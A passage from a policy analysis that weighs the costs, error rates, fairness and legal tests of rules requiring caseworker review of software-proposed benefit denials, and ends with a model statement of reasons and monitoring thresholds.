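| **Total** | **$6.20m** | **$5.17m** | **$19.50m** |

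The error rates for Rule C imply that about 15 per cent of caseworkers' denials would be wrong, which is close to the measured rate for American food assistance. FNS's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 17 per cent of decisions to deny, terminate or suspend that assistance were inaccurate in fiscal year 2023. States use software for some of that work, so the figure is only a rough guide to human error.

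### Why Rule B beats Rule A

Rule B costs about $1.03 million less a year than Rule A, even if the agency puts no value on dignity. It directs caseworkers to the most expensive errors. About one proposed denial in 11 is wrong, compared with one approval in 57. Reviewing the 68,400 approvals as well would cost $4.1 million and could prevent at most $600,000 of harm.

Slow reviews would not change the result much. If every review took 20 days, the delay would add at most $112,000, because only 2,800 of the people waiting are eligible. The assumptions in the next table matter more. Each row changes one assumption and holds the rest fixed.

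| Assumption | Value in the case | Rule B stops beating Rule A |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials that caseworkers correct | 60% | below 42% |
| Right denials that caseworkers reverse | 3% | above 10% |
| Cost of a review | $60 | above $93 |
| Cost of a wrongful denial | $2,000 | below about $1,390 |
| Machine's wrongful denial rate | 4% | below about 2.7% |

Changing one assumption at a time can hide a problem, because a suspicious reviewer will probably catch more wrongful denials but also reverse more correct ones. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students a similar task, checking requests for court orders against people who had not responded to debt-collection lawsuits. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case.

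Students working without AI rejected 73 per cent of the requests with the most serious defects, but also 18 per cent of those without such defects. At these rates, Rule B would cost $6.6 million and do worse than Rule A, although its reviewers would catch more wrongful denials than assumed in this case. The 73 per cent figure comes from only 11 defective requests, so it could easily be too high or too low.

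Other students used an AI assistant that quoted the relevant evidence from the file. They rejected 82 per cent of the seriously defective requests and 9 per cent of the others. Those rates would lower the cost of Rule B to $4.8 million. But the assistant did not help prepare the requests. If an agency used the same model to propose a denial and to brief the reviewer, the briefing might repeat any mistake in the proposal.

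A better machine weakens the accuracy case for Rule B. If the machine erred 1 per cent of the time on each side, Rule A would cost $1.55 million and Rule B $2.98 million. To justify Rule B, the agency would then have to value a human review at about $47 for each person the machine proposed to deny. With a perfect machine, the figure would be $75. Reviewers may also get worse as the machine improves, because people pay less attention when errors are rare, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

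### What a human approval would have to be worth

Rule C costs $14.3 million more than Rule B. Both rules give a human decision to everyone the machine would have denied, so the extra money pays for human decisions for the 68,400 people the machine would have approved. To justify the extra cost, each of those decisions would have to be worth about $210. If caseworkers erred no more often than the machine, that figure would fall to about $144.

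At these prices, Rule C would cost more than Rule B even if caseworkers made no mistakes, because their pay alone would exceed the total cost of Rule B, including its errors. A defender of Rule C therefore has to argue that an eligible person is owed a human decision even when the machine would have approved the claim at once.

Surveys give some idea of whether $210 is plausible. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in Britain to rate their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI). When both were equally fast and accurate, the average answer was 45.4, only a slight preference for officials. The scale doesn't measure preferences in dollars, but the result offers little support for a figure as high as $210.

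The same survey suggests that the case sets the cost of delay too low. On average, British participants would accept a wrongful denial rate about 5 percentage points higher to get a decision one week sooner, and Americans in a separate sample would accept a rate 2.4 points higher. At $2,000 per wrongful denial, a week is therefore worth $100 per eligible person in the British sample and $48 in the American one, while the case assumes $14. At the survey values, the delay under Rule C would cost between $9.6 million and $20 million.

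Benefit claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants to let AI decide, by about 6 points on the scale in both countries. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An agency that wants to know what a human decision is worth should therefore ask claimants and report their answers separately.

Some evidence about how people react to decisions favours Rule C. Across ten studies of consumers, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues found in *Thumbs Up or Down* that people reacted less positively to an approval from an algorithm than to one from a person. The difference was smaller for refusals. If benefit claimants feel the same way, Rule B assigns its caseworkers to the decisions where their involvement affects people's reactions least. But these studies measured reactions, not whether an automatic approval wrongs anyone.

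People don't always want more human involvement either. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked British participants to choose between permit-issuing systems that combined people and AI. Participants preferred more human involvement for visas. For parking permits, they preferred more when officials had little discretion and less when officials had substantial discretion.

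### If the review is nominal

Now suppose that caseworkers under Rule B correct only 20 per cent of the wrongful denials and reverse 1 per cent of the right ones. Rule B then costs $7.12 million, or $920,000 more than Rule A. To make up the difference, the dignity of a human review would have to be worth about $29 to each of the 31,600 people the machine proposed to deny.

Respect for claimants' dignity is a weak reason to spend even $29 here, because caseworkers who miss four wrongful denials in five are probably not giving claimants much attention.

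Real reviewers can do even worse. Worledge and colleagues found that six of 92 randomly sampled requests for court orders had defects serious enough to prevent an order. The Los Angeles court, whose attorneys spent about four minutes on each case, had rejected none of the 92. If caseworkers never changed a decision, Rule B would cost $8.1 million, and the dignity each review provides would have to be worth the full $60 that the review costs.

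However, nominal review rarely costs $60. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes that staff cost $40 an hour and that checking one part of a file, or one AI warning, takes five to ten minutes. At that wage, $60 pays for 90 minutes, which is enough time to read the file and call the claimant. A ten-minute check would cost less than $7. At that price, even the nominal version of Rule B would cost $5.4 million and beat Rule A.

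A superficial review can therefore be a worthwhile check on errors. The agency can defend it on those grounds, as long as it doesn't also tell claimants that someone has listened to them.

Canada's immigration department uses a version of Rule B that avoids one cause of nominal review. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, its tools can approve an applicant's eligibility in routine cases but never refuse applications or recommend refusing them. Officers therefore receive the remaining files with no proposed refusal to defer to.

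The benefits agency could also hide the machine's result from its caseworkers, but they might guess it, because 91 per cent of the files under Rule B should end in denial. Canada hides the result from its officers too, but they approve most of the visitor applications they receive this way. The agency could make the result harder to guess by adding some files that the machine would approve.

### Who gets the corrections

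The totals also do not show how error rates differ between groups. Suppose 20,000 of the eligible people apply in a second language and the other 50,000 in their first. The machine wrongly denies 8 per cent of the second-language group and 2.4 per cent of the others, which gives the same total of 2,800.

| Wrongful denial rate | Second-language applicants | Other applicants | Gap (points) | Ratio |
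|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 8.0% | 2.4% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Rule B | 4.1% | 0.6% | 3.5 | 6.8 |

Rule B lowers the rate of wrongful denials in both groups and narrows the gap between the two rates, but it doubles their ratio. The ratio rises because caseworkers correct 75 per cent of the wrongful denials among first-language applicants and only 49 per cent among second-language applicants. An agency that looked only at the ratio would choose Rule A and wrongly deny 780 more second-language applicants a year.

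The ratio is still a useful warning about the quality of review. If interpreters raised the correction rate for second-language applicants to 75 per cent, they would prevent another 420 wrongful denials, worth $840,000. Hiring them would produce a net benefit as long as they cost less than that.

### The legal tests on the same facts

Rule B passes the *Mathews* test because, for each proposed denial, it prevents an average of $106 of harm and costs $74, counting the extra wrongful grants. With these inputs, the test is the same calculation as the cost-benefit analysis that leaves out dignity. The test may not apply to first-time applicants.

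An absolute limit can lead to a different choice, depending on its wording. "Only a person may decide a claim" would require Rule C and lead to 3,780 more wrongful denials than Rule B. "Nobody may be denied unless a person has considered the claim and agreed" would allow Rule B. The table uses the second wording.

| Option | *Mathews*, or cost-benefit without dignity | No denial without a person's agreement |
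|---|---|---|
| Rule B as assumed, compared with Rule A | Passes | Met |
| Rule B with nominal review at $60 | Fails | Not met, because nobody really considers the claim |
| Rule B when the machine errs 1% of the time | Fails | Met |
| Rule C, compared with Rule B | Fails | Met |

The two approaches lead to different conclusions about a very accurate machine. The agency should therefore decide in advance how much it would pay to keep the reviews if they no longer paid for themselves. The model statement below sets that amount at $50 per proposed denial. The figure is a moral judgment, and a critic could reasonably propose $10 or $200.

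### Data for reviewing the rule

An agency that counts only incorrect payments will miss wrongful denials. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, points out that a state could reduce its payment error rate for food assistance to zero by denying everyone. The agency has to recheck denials as well. There is a precedent in American unemployment insurance. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* covers state samples of both paid and denied claims.

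The agency also has to define its measure narrowly. FNS explains that the national error rate, which was 43.81 per cent in fiscal year 2024, counts unclear notices, late action and faulty procedures as well as wrongful denials and cut-offs. FRAC nonetheless treats it as the share of eligible people wrongly denied or cut off.

Caseworkers' rate of agreement with the machine is a poor trigger by itself. EDPS cites an audit which found that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95 per cent of cases, and suggests that such a high rate casts doubt on their independent judgment. But in the invented case, good reviewers would agree with the machine 92 per cent of the time and nominal ones 97 per cent. Planted test files would distinguish the two groups more clearly. EDPS describes a similar method in airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images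 and shows screeners whether they caught them.

Rechecking 1,000 confirmed denials a year would find about 39 wrong ones if caseworkers correct 60 per cent of the machine's wrongful denials, and about 55 if they correct only 42 per cent. Chance could shift either count by about a dozen, so the agency should combine two years of results or take a larger sample.

### A model statement of reasons

> Software may approve a claim, but a caseworker must review every denial it proposes. We expect this to prevent about 1,680 wrongful denials a year and cause about 860 wrongful grants, at a staff cost of $1.9 million. We expect a net gain of about $1 million a year compared with letting the software decide alone, without counting any value for dignity. We also require the review because we owe anyone refused support a hearing from someone who can change the decision and must answer for it. If the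 software improved, we would still pay up to $50 per proposed denial for that reason alone. The caseworker must try to speak with the claimant and must have the evidence, time, training and authority to reverse the denial. We do not require a person to approve claims, because we estimate that having caseworkers decide every claim would delay eligible people by 20 days and wrongly deny 3,780 more of them. Our reviewers correct fewer errors for people who apply in a second language, so we will provide interpreters. We will publish the figures below every year and review the rule if any crosses its limit.

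| Figure | Limit | What the agency would reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials that caseworkers correct | Below 42% | Reviewers' time, training and authority |
| Right denials that caseworkers reverse | Above 10% | The evidence needed to reverse a denial |
| Difference in correction rates between language groups | Above 10 points after one year | Interpreters and the way caseworkers contact claimants |
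| Average wait for a review | Above 20 days | Staffing, and provisional payments |
| Machine's wrongful denial rate | Below 2.7% | Whether the rule now depends on its dignity reason |
| Net cost of the rule per proposed denial | Above $50 | Whether to keep the rule |
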